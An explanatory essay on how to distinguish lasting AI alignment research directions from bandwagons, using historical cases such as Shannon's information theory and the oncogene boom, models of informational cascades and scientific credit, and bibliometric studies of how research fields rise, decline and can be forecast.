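# Telling lasting alignment research directions from bandwagons

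## What makes a research direction a bandwagon, and what makes it last

AI alignment research asks how to build and deploy AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight and control. This definition follows *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a grant announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The field has no agreed method, and researchers pursue many directions, also called agendas. A research direction is a question together with the methods a group uses to pursue it. For example, some groups try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity (interpretability), while others look for inputs that make a model misbehave.

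A bandwagon is a research direction that people join mainly because others are joining, and faster than evidence for it accumulates. A direction lasts if people still use its results or methods, even if under another name, after the initial attention fades. A bandwagon can also last, and researchers and funders have to choose directions long before anyone can tell which ones will.

One charity, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), supplies a large part of the money. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The next largest entries for 2026 in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose figures are often best guesses, are the OpenAI Foundation at $250 million and Longview Philanthropy,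 which mostly advises donors, at $200 million. AI companies also employ their own alignment researchers. Governments contribute through programmes such as AISI's Alignment Project, a £27 million fund with company and charity backing, which chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications.

Backing a fad and abandoning a lasting direction both do harm. Backing a fad wastes money and, worse, people's time. Coefficient Giving's own bottleneck is staff time, and a student who spends a doctorate on a dead topic does not get the years back. In safety work, a developer might also trust a method that does not work and release a system it would otherwise have held back. The harm from abandoning a lasting direction is harder to see. The people who know how to do the work scatter, and nobody publishes the results they would have had. Neural networks, which were out of favour for long stretches before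 2012, are the usual example. Funders can also decide quickly. Coefficient Giving took twelve days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

### Shannon's warning

In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published a theory of how much information a telephone line, a radio link or any other channel can carry. He defined an information rate for the source of the messages and a capacity for the channel, and proved that errors are unavoidable when the rate exceeds the capacity. When the rate is below the capacity, some code makes errors as rare as one likes, though with complicated encoding and a long delay.

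Information theory soon became more famous than its results justified. *TMI*, a chapter of a Shannon biography, describes the publicity. In December 1953 *Fortune* magazine suggested that peace and security might depend more on applying the theory than on bombs and power plants. Shannon had read a draft and unsuccessfully asked for a more modest opening. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, who chaired the radio engineers' group on information theory, asked his colleagues whether they should branch out into management, biology, psychology and linguistics.

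In "The Bandwagon" (1956), Shannon wrote that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but only through "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification". He also thought the subject's prosperity could collapse overnight once people noticed that words like *entropy* and *redundancy* do not solve every problem. He advised colleagues to publish fewer and better papers.

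Later judgements support Shannon fairly well. His old colleague John Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, found most of the papers on the subject through 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work, and the original theorems still of primary importance. Pierce was hardly neutral, but the theory's history in psychology also supports Shannon. Psychologists applied it with some success to choice reaction times and pattern perception, but these applications dwindled within a couple of decades. Nelson recounts in *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* that this was partly because psychologists had trouble quantifying how uncertain people feel and connecting that to how good or bad the outcomes are.

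The name "information theory" covered two research directions. The mathematics of coding lasted, while most of the bandwagon came from attempts to apply its vocabulary in other fields. Anyone who judged Shannon's theorems by the average paper that invoked them would have rejected a sound theory.

### Fujimura's portable package

The sociologist Joan Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, defined a scientific bandwagon as a situation in which large numbers of researchers, laboratories and organisations "commit their resources to one approach to a problem". Her example was the oncogene theory, which holds that certain normal genes in our cells can turn into genes that cause cancer. The theory spread together with recombinant DNA techniques, methods for moving a piece of DNA from one organism into another, copying it in bacteria and reading its sequence.

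Fujimura attributes its rapid spread to what she called a package, a theory bundled with standard procedures that are specified closely enough that newcomers need little judgement of their own or trial and error. One researcher described his work to her in 1983 as a sequence of obvious steps: identify the protein that helps turn a normal cell cancerous, clone its gene, and sequence the gene. A tumour virologist, a molecular biologist and a graduate student could all adopt the package without giving up the concerns of their own field, and it gave each of them publishable results quickly.

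Funding then rose, from 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million listed by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1983 to 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that rise may be relabelling, since the NIH had no oncogene category before 1983. Fujimura writes that by 1984 researchers were joining primarily because oncogene research was a bandwagon. She based this on interviews and laboratory observation, so it is hard to tell how many of them joined for that reason.

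Fujimura's definition of a bandwagon doesn't mention evidence. In the narrower sense, a bandwagon is a direction that people join faster than the evidence justifies, and it is less clear that her case qualifies. In 1984, a writer in *Science* called the evidence that oncogenes cause human cancer circumstantial but rapidly accumulating. The theory did survive. The publisher of *Crafting Science*, Fujimura's later book on the same research, describes these genes as "now thought to make normal cells cancerous".

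A portable package lets bad ideas spread as fast as good ones. It is also a large part of why a method can outlive the theory it came with, so ease of adoption is poor evidence of whether a research direction will last. The nearest equivalent in alignment is probably the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features.

### Four kinds of success

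People who call a direction successful may mean that it is popular, that its claims are true, that others use its methods, or, in alignment, that it makes AI systems safer. In practice, a direction can meet some of these standards but not others.

The familiar case is a research direction that becomes popular even though its claims are false. Behavioural geneticists spent years publishing on candidate genes, which were chosen in advance because biology suggested they might cause a trait, and most of the reported links failed to replicate in larger studies. A true result can also be of little use outside its own field. Shannon's theorem is as true in psychology as in engineering, but it was far less useful to psychologists.

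A direction can also be useful when its founding claim turns out to be poorly supported. The US Viral Cancer Program, which began in 1964 and cost almost $1 billion, rested on the premise that viruses cause many human cancers. By the time Fujimura wrote, researchers had reported links between some human cancers and one family of viruses, but they had traced no naturally occurring tumour to the cancer genes found in viruses. Those viral genes nevertheless led researchers to their counterparts in normal cells, and so to the oncogene theory. The director of the National Cancer Institute, who had a programme to defend, said the knowledge gained had justified the whole budget. Fujimura treats his remark as salesmanship, but the viral research did contribute to the oncogene theory.

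Popularity and usefulness can make it hard to tell whether a research direction improves safety. Training chatbots to give answers people prefer is popular and commercially useful, and many researchers count it as alignment work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the usual benchmarks for this work measure anything beyond general ability. It reduced the results of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks to one number per model, each model's position on the single axis along which the models differed most, and correlated that number with scores on safety benchmarks. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote between two anonymous models. Ordinary capability benchmarks correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so the two alignment benchmarks behaved much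 like capability tests. Preference training may still make models safer in ways that these benchmarks miss, but a rising score on them is not evidence of that.

### How a direction ends

A research direction can end because evidence refutes its central claims. It can also end by absorption, when its methods become so ordinary that nobody thinks of them as a direction any more. Recombinant DNA methods, for example, required specialist skills in the mid-1970s, but Fujimura found that by the early 1980s they were standardised enough for biologists in other fields to use in their own laboratories. Or researchers may continue the work under a new name, as many neural network researchers did when they began to call their subject deep learning.

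Of the three endings, only refutation is plainly a failure, but all three can cause the same fall in papers that use the old name or cite the founding work. You can tell them apart by looking for the method in other people's work.

Names also mislead when a label spreads without its method. In a 1961 textbook, excerpted in Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016), Pierce complained of "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas". A single direction may also end in several ways at once. Administrators broke up the Viral Cancer Program in 1980 and spread its parts among other programmes, while many of its virologists moved to studying cellular oncogenes. Asking separately whether the premise, the techniques and the people failed is more useful than asking whether the whole programme did.

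### Counting papers

Much of the evidence about fads comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, which is based on citations. Citation counts measure attention, including criticism. They also undercount work that has been absorbed into common practice, because few people cite the origin of a routine tool.

Raw paper counts mislead for a different reason, which is that science as a whole keeps growing. Publication share corrects for this by dividing a topic's papers in a year by all papers that year. For example, the LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, based on title and abstract. It counted 9 safety papers out of 2,701 in 2019 and 999 out of 11,979 in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. The number of safety papers grew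 111-fold, but the total number of papers grew more than fourfold, so the share rose about 25-fold, from 0.3% to 8.3%.

A field's share of research depends on which papers are counted. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers a far wider body of literature through the end of 2023, found that AI safety made up only a tiny share. Counts of conference papers also leave out blog posts, reports and preprints, where much alignment work appears. The LessWrong count found only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to keep a model from doing damage even if its goals are bad. Yet Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that pioneered the agenda.

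A change in share also doesn't show that anyone has settled a question. Adversarial robustness, or making models withstand deliberately misleading inputs, was the largest safety topic at these conferences from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Yet Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that even the toy version of the problem, resisting tiny changes to an input, is still largely unsolved after a decade of heavy work.

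Names are a weak way to track a topic, so some studies track research communities instead. They use software to group papers that cite one another heavily. Each group represents a community working on roughly one problem, and it can stay identifiable when its members rename the subject.

With communities in hand, one can ask whether some early sign warns of a collapse, an abrupt and lasting fall in the attention a topic receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst follows 200 communities for ten years and 20 of them collapse. The base rate, the share of cases in which the event happens before anyone consults an indicator, is 10%. The analyst's indicator gives 30 warnings:

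| | Collapsed | Did not collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| No warning | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Precision is the share of warnings that prove right, here 12 of 30, or 40%. Recall is the share of collapses that the indicator predicted, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The indicator is right in 174 of 200 cases, or 87%, which is worse than the 90% a forecaster would get by never predicting a collapse. It is still informative, because a community with a warning is four times as likely to collapse as one picked at random.

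Precision also depends on how common collapses are. The same indicator catches 60% of collapses and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy communities. In a field where 20 communities in 1,000 collapse, it gives 12 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so its precision falls to 11%.

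## Why researchers and money crowd into one topic

Paper counts can show that a topic is crowded, but not why. Researchers may be copying one another's judgement, competing for credit, following grant money or picking up a method because it is easy to use, and often several of these happen together. Separating these causes helps because evidence against the topic stops some of them but has little effect on others.

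### Copying other people's choices

An informational cascade begins when people have good reason to ignore their own evidence and copy whoever chose before them. Two papers worked out the idea separately in 1992. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* includes academics who pick a "hot" topic among its examples. In another example, 100 diners choose between two restaurants. General opinion slightly favours the worse one, and the only diner whose own evidence also favours it chooses first. All 100 end up there, although the other 99 had evidence for the better one. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, gives a version that readers can work through by hand.

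Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether to join a new research direction, which is as likely to be good as bad. Each has private evidence, perhaps from a pilot experiment, that is right 70% of the time. They can see whether earlier researchers joined, but not what evidence they had. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced decides by tossing a coin.

If the direction is bad, the first researcher joins only if the pilot experiment misleads them, which has a 30% chance. Once the first has joined, the second also joins if misled (30%). If the second has correct evidence (70%), it cancels what the first person's choice revealed, and the second decides by coin toss. The second therefore follows the first with probability 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65, and both join with probability 0.30 × 0.65 = 19.5%. By the same reasoning, both stay out with probability 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5%, and they split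 in the remaining 21% of cases.

If both join, the third researcher knows that the first had favourable evidence and that the second probably did. If the third's own evidence is unfavourable, it cancels the first's, but the second's probably favourable evidence still leaves a 57% chance that the direction is good. So the third joins either way. The fourth learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position as the third, so the fourth and everybody afterwards join too. If the first two split, their evidence cancels and the third is in the same position as the first. The process repeats in pairs until a pair agrees, so the chance of ending in the wrong cascade is 0.195 / (1 − 0.21) = 24.7%.

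Copying helps a little, since people in a cascade are right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if they decide alone. But if eleven researchers shared their evidence and followed the majority, they would be right 92% of the time. Cascades also start early, with a 79% chance of one after two people and a 96% chance after four. Once a cascade has started, more people joining it doesn't add evidence for the direction.

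A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little new evidence can end it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch prove that one public result can be enough, even if it is weaker than a single person's private evidence. They also calculated that when private evidence is right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the correct cascade after 1,000 people is 81% with no public results, 86% with an average of one and 98% with an average of ten.

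*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of thirty years of this work by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), points out that overconfident people are useful to the group because their choices reveal what they know. In the 70% example, a second researcher who always trusted their own evidence would raise the chance of a correct outcome from 75% to 81%. But if a respected expert chooses first and is even slightly better informed, everybody copies, and the whole field relies on one person's evidence. A grant panel could guard against this by voting in reverse order of seniority, as judges in the ancient Hebrew high court did, according to the Talmud.

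The mathematics is sound, but it depends on the assumptions. Cascades are certain to start eventually if people choose between a few options and their evidence can take only a limited number of values. The review explains that if some people can receive arbitrarily strong evidence, the crowd eventually gets the answer right, though it may take very long. More importantly for research, people in the basic model learn nothing after they join, whereas real researchers run and publish experiments, and this public evidence breaks cascades. A wrong cascade in research should therefore be short, unless researchers keep their failures to themselves. Cascades explain well how a bandwagon can start on little evidence, but they are less useful for explaining how it can last ten years.

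### Credit for being first

Scientists get credit mainly for being the first to make a discovery, and those who come second get little or nothing. Sociologists call this the priority rule. Several philosophers have argued that it spreads researchers out, though one might expect it to produce crowds because everybody wants the most promising discovery.

The argument starts with Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If *n* people use a method, its chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the most the method can achieve with unlimited staff and *k* measures how fast extra people help. If every chemist sensibly uses the better method, nobody tries the other, and the community fails whenever only the other would have worked. For *N* chemists and methods with ceilings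 *p*₁ and *p*₂, the best number to put on the first method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

Now let the chemists be selfish and want only a prize for the discovery. Each has an equal share in the chance that their method succeeds, so people leave a crowded method once their share in it falls below what they would get in the other. With 100 chemists, ceilings of 60% and 30%, and *k* = 0.1 (numbers chosen for illustration), the results are as follows:

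| Who decides | Better method | Worse method | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the better method | 100 | 0 | 60.0% |
| An ideal planner | 53 | 47 | 89.4% |
| Selfish prize-seekers | 68 | 32 | 88.7% |

The selfish chemists do almost as well as the planner. Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) went further, explaining the rule itself as a way to distribute effort among research programmes that benefits society. On this account, a promising topic attracts people until the shrinking share of credit turns newcomers away.

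Whether this happens depends on what scientists get credit for. Kitcher assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that journals award priority at publication, before anyone has repeated the experiment. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11%. Other papers had cited the studies that couldn't be repeated about as often as those that could. A false finding can therefore earn its discoverer full credit, and people can keep building on it.

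Kitcher also treats other researchers working on a method as rivals for a single prize. But when credit comes from citations, they are an audience as well, because people working on the same topic are the most likely to cite a paper. A crowd can then attract more people instead of turning them away. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself examined ways the priority rule can fail.

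### Crowding in gene research

Genetics is a good place to test which effect is stronger, because a topic there can be defined as a single gene. Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026), in *Academic Bubbles*, studied 857,025 papers on human protein-coding genes from 1980 to 2018. They theorize that searching for a new topic brings no reward until it succeeds, while work on an active topic brings citations whether or not the topic turns out to matter. Researchers who depend heavily on citations therefore stay with a topic after bad news about it, until it has run its course. They call this an academic bubble. In their model, researchers without that career pressure leave as soon as the bad news arrives.

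Popular genes may be popular because they are important. To measure importance separately, Lowery and colleagues counted the diseases that genome-wide association studies had linked to each gene. These studies scan the whole genome for variants that are more common in people with a disease, so their results don't depend on which genes researchers already favored. Papers on genes studied less than the median got 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers on better-studied genes of similar importance, a gap of about 7% of the average, 2.85. The comparison also adjusted for journal, year, type of disease and lead scientist.

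Some other difference between the genes could still explain the gap. Lowery and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that affects how much people study a gene but should not affect citations in any other way. Their instrument was whether the gene has a counterpart in mice, which makes it easier to study in the laboratory. The estimated penalty for an understudied gene was 6.9 citations a year (standard error 3.1). That can't be right for a typical paper, since the average paper gets fewer than three. Perhaps a mouse counterpart also raises citations by another route, such as people citing mouse studies more regardless of the gene. The result supports the direction of the effect, but the simple comparison is a better guide to its size.

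The findings on careers fit the theory too. Senior scientists and those employed directly by the US National Institutes of Health, who have less need to impress a hiring committee, worked on less crowded genes. Researchers outside the ten leading universities seemed to do the same, though the evidence for this is weaker. These groups differ from other scientists in many ways besides career pressure, and the study did not randomly assign people to jobs. Still, citations seem able to keep people in a topic after the evidence has turned against it, which a cascade cannot easily do.

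Crowding also affects medicine. Papers on the more studied genes got more citations from clinical studies, though fewer from company patents. Patent citations are very rare, about one per thousand papers a year, so the patent result deserves little weight.

### Money that arrives together

David Budtz Pedersen and Vincent Hendricks (2014), in *Science Bubbles*, compared fashions in research funding with a bubble in a financial market. Investors lose money and then confidence when a market bubble bursts, but in science, they argued, truth and reliability suffer first. Budtz Pedersen (2014), in *Overhyped and concentrated investments in research funding*, used neuroscience as an example, warning that very high expectations there could draw money and new ideas away from other research. If funders did not spread their risks, the public and politicians might lose confidence in science as they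 had in banks after 2008.

Such a bubble starts with a promise large enough to attract a government or a major donor. Constant competition for grants sustains it, because researchers have reason to describe their work in the terms funders currently favour. This relabelling makes the topic look even busier, as may have happened with the oncogene grants of the 1980s. The bubble ends when a programme runs out of time or the promise visibly fails.

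Events in neuroscience support only part of the warning. One of the largest projects of the period, the European Union's Human Brain Project, ran from 2013 to 2023 and ended without the simulation of a whole human brain that its founder had promised. Expectations were inflated, at least in that case. But one project's failed promise is much less than a general loss of confidence in science, and Budtz Pedersen gave no date or measure for judging his forecast. The bubble is best treated as an analogy that points to a real risk, because unlike the cascade and credit models, it doesn't include a calculation of when crowding should begin or end.

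Concentrated funding is a problem even when no topic is fashionable. If ten funders judge a direction independently, their mistakes partly cancel, but if one funder supplies most of the money, or the other nine copy it, its mistakes affect the whole field. AI safety is vulnerable to this because so much of its money comes from Coefficient Giving. However, a single large funder can afford to deliberately back several competing directions, which ten small funders competing for the same success might not do.

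### Methods that are easy to copy

Fujimura's package of a theory and standard procedures can spread even if researchers don't copy each other's judgement, because newcomers can see for themselves that it produces papers. It starts to spread when somebody turns a difficult technique into a recipe, and it continues as long as the recipe yields publishable results.

Stoeger and Nunes Amaral (2022), in *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes*, report that research concentrates on a few genes mainly because their physical, chemical and biological properties made them easier to investigate before the genome was sequenced. *Less Than Half Gene Citations Stem from Gene Regulatory Networks* (2021) attributes roughly a quarter of gene studies to social reinforcement, in which past attention to a gene produces more attention. The two results are compatible, since convenience can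 decide which genes people study first, and habit and citations can keep them working on those genes after new tools have made the other genes just as easy to study.

The mouse comparison suggests that a single convenience has a small effect, since having a mouse counterpart lowered the chance that a paper's gene was understudied by about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points. But dozens of small conveniences could add up if they favour the same genes.

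This mechanism depends less than the other three on whether the underlying theory is true, so evidence against the theory may not stop the crowding. The crowding usually stops when the easy results run out, or when the method becomes so ordinary that using it is no longer enough to get a paper published. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that a similar preference for tractable problems has shaped his field.

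### When a crowd is useful

A funder does not have to avoid crowds, because some problems yield nothing until enough people work on them. Kitcher also considered this case, describing a method whose chance of success grows slowly at first, then quickly once it has a critical mass of researchers, then slowly again.

Suppose 100 scientists all use a method with a maximum chance of success of 60%, so each has a 0.6% chance of winning the prize. A second method reaches its maximum chance of success, 30%, when 30 people use it. Under Kitcher's formula, the first scientist to switch to it has about a 0.1% chance of winning, so nobody switches. If eight people switch together, each has a 0.66% chance, slightly more than before. After that, others can improve their chances by switching one at a time, until about a third of the community uses the second method.

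Kitcher's answer was that a laboratory head can bring a whole group into a direction at once. Enthusiasm can serve the same purpose, because people who are somewhat too optimistic about a hard idea may supply the effort it needs before the evidence alone would justify joining. This is the best argument for tolerating some bandwagons, but it applies only to directions that need a minimum number of researchers to succeed, and people who back a failing direction can always say that it needs a few more.

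Generous credit can have a similar benefit. In the model of Lowery and colleagues, paying researchers only when a topic succeeds exposes them to so much risk that too few take part, and sometimes nobody does. Citations insure researchers against that risk, so a university may do best to reward work on every topic, including some bubbles, to get the good work done at all. Kleinberg and Oren, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, likewise show that a community can become more productive when some questions earn more credit than they deserve. Both results are proved in models where the designer of the rewards knows far more about the topics than any real funder does.

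A community can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a good idea too soon. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move continents. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift anyway. Kitcher argues that the community was better off because they did, without claiming that their choice was reasonable.

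The philosopher Kevin Zollman built a model of this situation. Scientists repeatedly choose between two methods whose success rates they don't know. Each uses whichever method looks better to them, shares the results with some colleagues and updates their beliefs. Unlike people in a cascade, they see one another's evidence. They can still settle on the worse method, because a method that nobody uses produces no new evidence.

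Suppose, for example, the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 55%. In ten trials, the new method has a 26% chance of succeeding fewer than five times, which would make it look worse than the old one. Even in a hundred trials, it has a 13% chance of succeeding fewer than fifty times. If everybody hears the discouraging result at once and drops the new method, nobody will find out that it was better. If the news travels slowly, a few people will still be testing it when better results come in.

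In Zollman's simulations, communities with fewer connections between scientists were more likely to settle on the better method, though they took longer. Stubbornness had a similar benefit. But when he combined stubbornness with poor communication, disagreement lasted so long that the community failed to adopt the better method in a reasonable time. He argued that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough to test the options and then ends.

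The comparison between networks comes from simulation, and Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later found that sparse communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the community is small, evidence is scarce and the two methods are close in quality. The model also assumes that scientists report results honestly and that success is easy to measure, but people in alignment often disagree about what would count as success.

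The cascade model seems to imply that researchers should share everything, and Zollman's that they should share less. A funder can avoid the drawbacks of hiding evidence and still keep an unpopular method under test by publishing all results, paying a minority to continue testing the method, and setting a date to review it. The effect may be modest. *Modeling herding behavior and its risks* (Weisberg, 2013) found that herding persisted across many variations of its models, and that rewards for risky research, of the kind the US National Science Foundation had recently announced, improved a community's progress by a small but significant amount.

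## How topics grow and decline, and how far growth can be forecast

Copying, competition for credit, concentrated funding and convenient methods can all make a topic's share of publications rise, peak and then fall. In *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021) looked for a common shape in these histories. They grouped 1.46 million papers posted by 2018 on arXiv, a server where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists share papers before publication, by the server's 175 subject tags.

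### The usual curve

For each field, Singh and colleagues calculated its share of all papers on the server in each year. They then fitted a Gumbel curve, which looks like a bell curve with a steep rise and a long tail. If *t* is the number of years since the field's first paper, the curve is

*G*(*t*) = (1/*β*) e^(−*x*) e^(−e^(−*x*)), where *x* = (*t* − *α*)/*β*.

Here *α* is the time of the peak and *β* sets the curve's width. For example, a field with *α* = 10 and *β* = 5 reaches half its peak share around year 5, peaks in year 10 and falls back to half around year 17. About 63% of the area under any Gumbel curve lies after the peak, so most of a field's papers appear while its share is falling.

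Singh and colleagues kept only fields with at least ten years of papers, a single peak, and at least three years of data on both sides of that peak. This left 72 of the 175 fields, and the Gumbel curve fitted 66 of them. The test was lenient because it checked only whether the data contradicted the curve, and no field had more than about thirty yearly points. Still, the Gumbel curve followed the long tails better than a symmetric bell curve did.

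A falling share is normal even for a healthy field. The number of papers on the server doubled about every six years, or 12% a year. A field that doubled its output every eight years would lose about 16% of its share in six years, even though it was publishing more than ever.

The study included only fields that had peaked, so it could not have found fields that never decline. It also required a single peak, which excluded fields that fell out of favour and came back, as neural networks did. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling such fields as several waves of interest. A funder who took the 66 fields as typical would underestimate the chance that an unfashionable direction recovers.

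Singh and colleagues also divided each field's life into five stages, from creation to late decay, and compared the papers and authors at each stage:

| Average | Creation | Late decay |
|---|---|---|
| Subject tags per paper | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
| How far the authors were through their own list of papers | 8% | 60% |
| Tags an author used over a whole career | 16.9 | 7.9 |
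| Papers an author posted over a whole career | 55 | 27 |

Small teams that combine distant subjects start new fields, and larger, more specialised teams continue them. Papers from the adoption stage, between creation and the peak, received the most citations. Timing probably explains part of these differences, since people who posted early in a field's life had more years to accumulate papers and tags by 2018, and teams were growing throughout science. The author figures also cover only people who had registered a personal identifier. Nobody can assign a paper to one of these stages until the field has peaked, so funders can't use them to predict when a growing field will start to decline.

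### Topics that run out and topics that get used

One explanation for the long decline is that a topic runs out of things to discover. Attaccalite and Barland (2012), in *Trends in condensed matter physics*, expressed this with an equation normally used for animal populations that have a limited supply of food. Let *P* be the fraction of scientists working on a topic and *K* the fraction it can support, given the discoveries, grants and citations still available. Then

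d*P*/d*t* = *rP*(1 − *P*/*K*) and d*K*/d*t* = −*sP*.

Scientists join a topic at rate *r* while there is room, and those already working on it use up the room at rate *s*. If *s* is much smaller than *r*, the topic grows roughly as e^(*rt*) at first and eventually shrinks as e^(−*st*). How fast a topic grows early on therefore gives little information about how fast it will decline.

Attaccalite and Barland fitted a simplified version to 28 topics, using keyword searches of physics abstracts from 1950 to 2011. Research on fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules, took off suddenly around 1991. Its share then declined by only about 3% a year, a rate that would halve it in 23 years. Topics that peaked before 1995 had an average lifetime of about 25 years, and later ones about 10. Fashions may be getting shorter, but the recent declines had only begun by 2011, and Attaccalite and Barland left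 the question open.

Some topics did not rise and then decline. Work on silicon, lasers and density functional theory, a method for calculating the properties of materials from their electrons, grew at least as fast as physics as a whole. Attaccalite and Barland suggest that these topics had wide uses in industry or basic research, while the topics that declined had fewer. That is plausible, but they judged usefulness after seeing which topics had lasted, without measuring it separately.

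Manufacturers used the giant magnetoresistance effect in the read heads of hard disks, yet its share of physics papers peaked around 1994 and then fell faster than the shares of 19 of the other 27 topics. Physicists may have little left to publish about a discovery once engineers have put it into a product.

### Defining a successful forecast

Researchers try to forecast growth from signs that are visible beforehand. Small (2005), in *Tracking and Predicting Growth Areas in Science*, grouped papers that are often cited together and found that the age of a group's most cited papers was associated with its growth in the following period. From 2011 to 2017 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, paid several teams to detect emerging science and technology in a programme called FUSE. Murdick, who was the programme's founding manager, and Klavans report in *Keeping Pace with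 the Frontier* (2026) that no team fully met FUSE's accuracy requirements.

FUSE struggled even to define accuracy, and its managers eventually borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. The critical success index is TP/(TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct warnings, FP counts false alarms and FN counts events that nobody warned of. It leaves out the many cases with no forecast and no event, so a forecaster who never gives a warning scores zero. The indicator in the first section's invented example would score 12/(12 + 18 + 8), or 32%. Forecasters who warn of a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three and catch about half of the storms, which gives an index of 25%, and FUSE adopted that as its target.

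Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, applied this standard to every field of science. They used citation links to sort about 39 million papers into 91,726 research communities and later built a second, larger map. A community grows exceptionally if its publication share rises by at least 8% a year, measured from its previous peak to a date three years after the forecast:

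growth = (share in the target year / share in the peak year)^(1/years between them) − 1.

The threshold of 8% growth a year is based on the 10% revenue growth that business analysts use to pick out attractive markets, minus about 2% for the yearly growth of the literature. To meet it, a community at its peak when the forecast is made must increase its share by 26% in three years.

Measuring from the peak stops a temporary dip from making growth look faster than it is. For example, one community grew by 14.8% a year from 2014 to 2017, but by only 6.3% a year from its peak in 2012, so its growth didn't count as exceptional. The rule also makes it almost impossible for a late revival to count. A community that peaked ten years before the forecast would need to reach 2.7 times its old peak within three years. In the 2013 data, only 4 of the 13,150 larger communities that were more than five years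 past their peak grew exceptionally.

Simply setting a new peak is much easier. Of the 10,663 communities that were at their peak in 2011, 31% went higher in 2012, compared with 3.9% of the 47,532 that had peaked more than five years earlier. These older communities were so numerous that they accounted for about a fifth of all new peaks in 2012, although some were probably tiny, with shares that vary a lot from year to year.

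### The four-part score

Klavans and colleagues tested ten possible predictors and kept four. The number of papers, reviews and references in a community added almost nothing to them. The four are:

- stage, which is 1/(years since the peak + 1);
- the youth of the community's papers over the past ten years;
- the change in the youth of the work those papers cite, compared with the community's own past;
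- the number of papers in the 250 most cited journals.

They expressed each as a number of standard deviations above or below the average community, then combined them:

score = 0.292 × stage + 0.473 × youth of papers + 0.100 × change in youth of references + 0.113 × papers in top journals.

In 2014 the highest-scoring community in computing was software-defined networks, which are computer networks run by central software instead of by settings on each device. Its score was

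0.292 × 3.47 + 0.473 × 5.03 + 0.100 × 0.54 + 0.113 × 3.12 = 1.01 + 2.38 + 0.05 + 0.35 = 3.80 (after rounding).

Stage and the youth of the papers supplied 89% of the total, so the score mainly reflects momentum. The forecast was right. The community's share grew by 45.9% a year and roughly tripled by 2017. Eight of the ten highest-scoring computing communities passed the 8% threshold:

| Community, 2014 | Score | Yearly growth in share to 2017 |
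|---|---|---|
| Software-defined networks | 3.80 | 45.9% |
| Direct communication between devices | 3.60 | 27.8% |
| Mobile security and malware | 3.36 | 11.2% |
| Detecting events on Twitter | 3.36 | 9.3% |
| Nature-inspired optimisation | 3.33 | 17.9% |
| Moving computation off phones | 3.32 | 34.6% |
| Monitoring household appliances | 3.29 | 4.4% |
| Energy use of mobile phone networks | 3.25 | −1.0% |
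| Wireless charging of electric vehicles | 3.25 | 20.2% |
| Internet of things | 3.21 | 54.8% |

These were the method's highest-confidence forecasts. Across all 3,261 larger computing communities, precision was 43% and recall 65%, an index of about 35%. Only 5% of those communities grew exceptionally, so a community the method flagged was about eight times as likely to do so as one picked at random. Six of nine broad fields met the FUSE standard. The method did worst in politics, law, economics and management, where precision was 20% and recall 30%.

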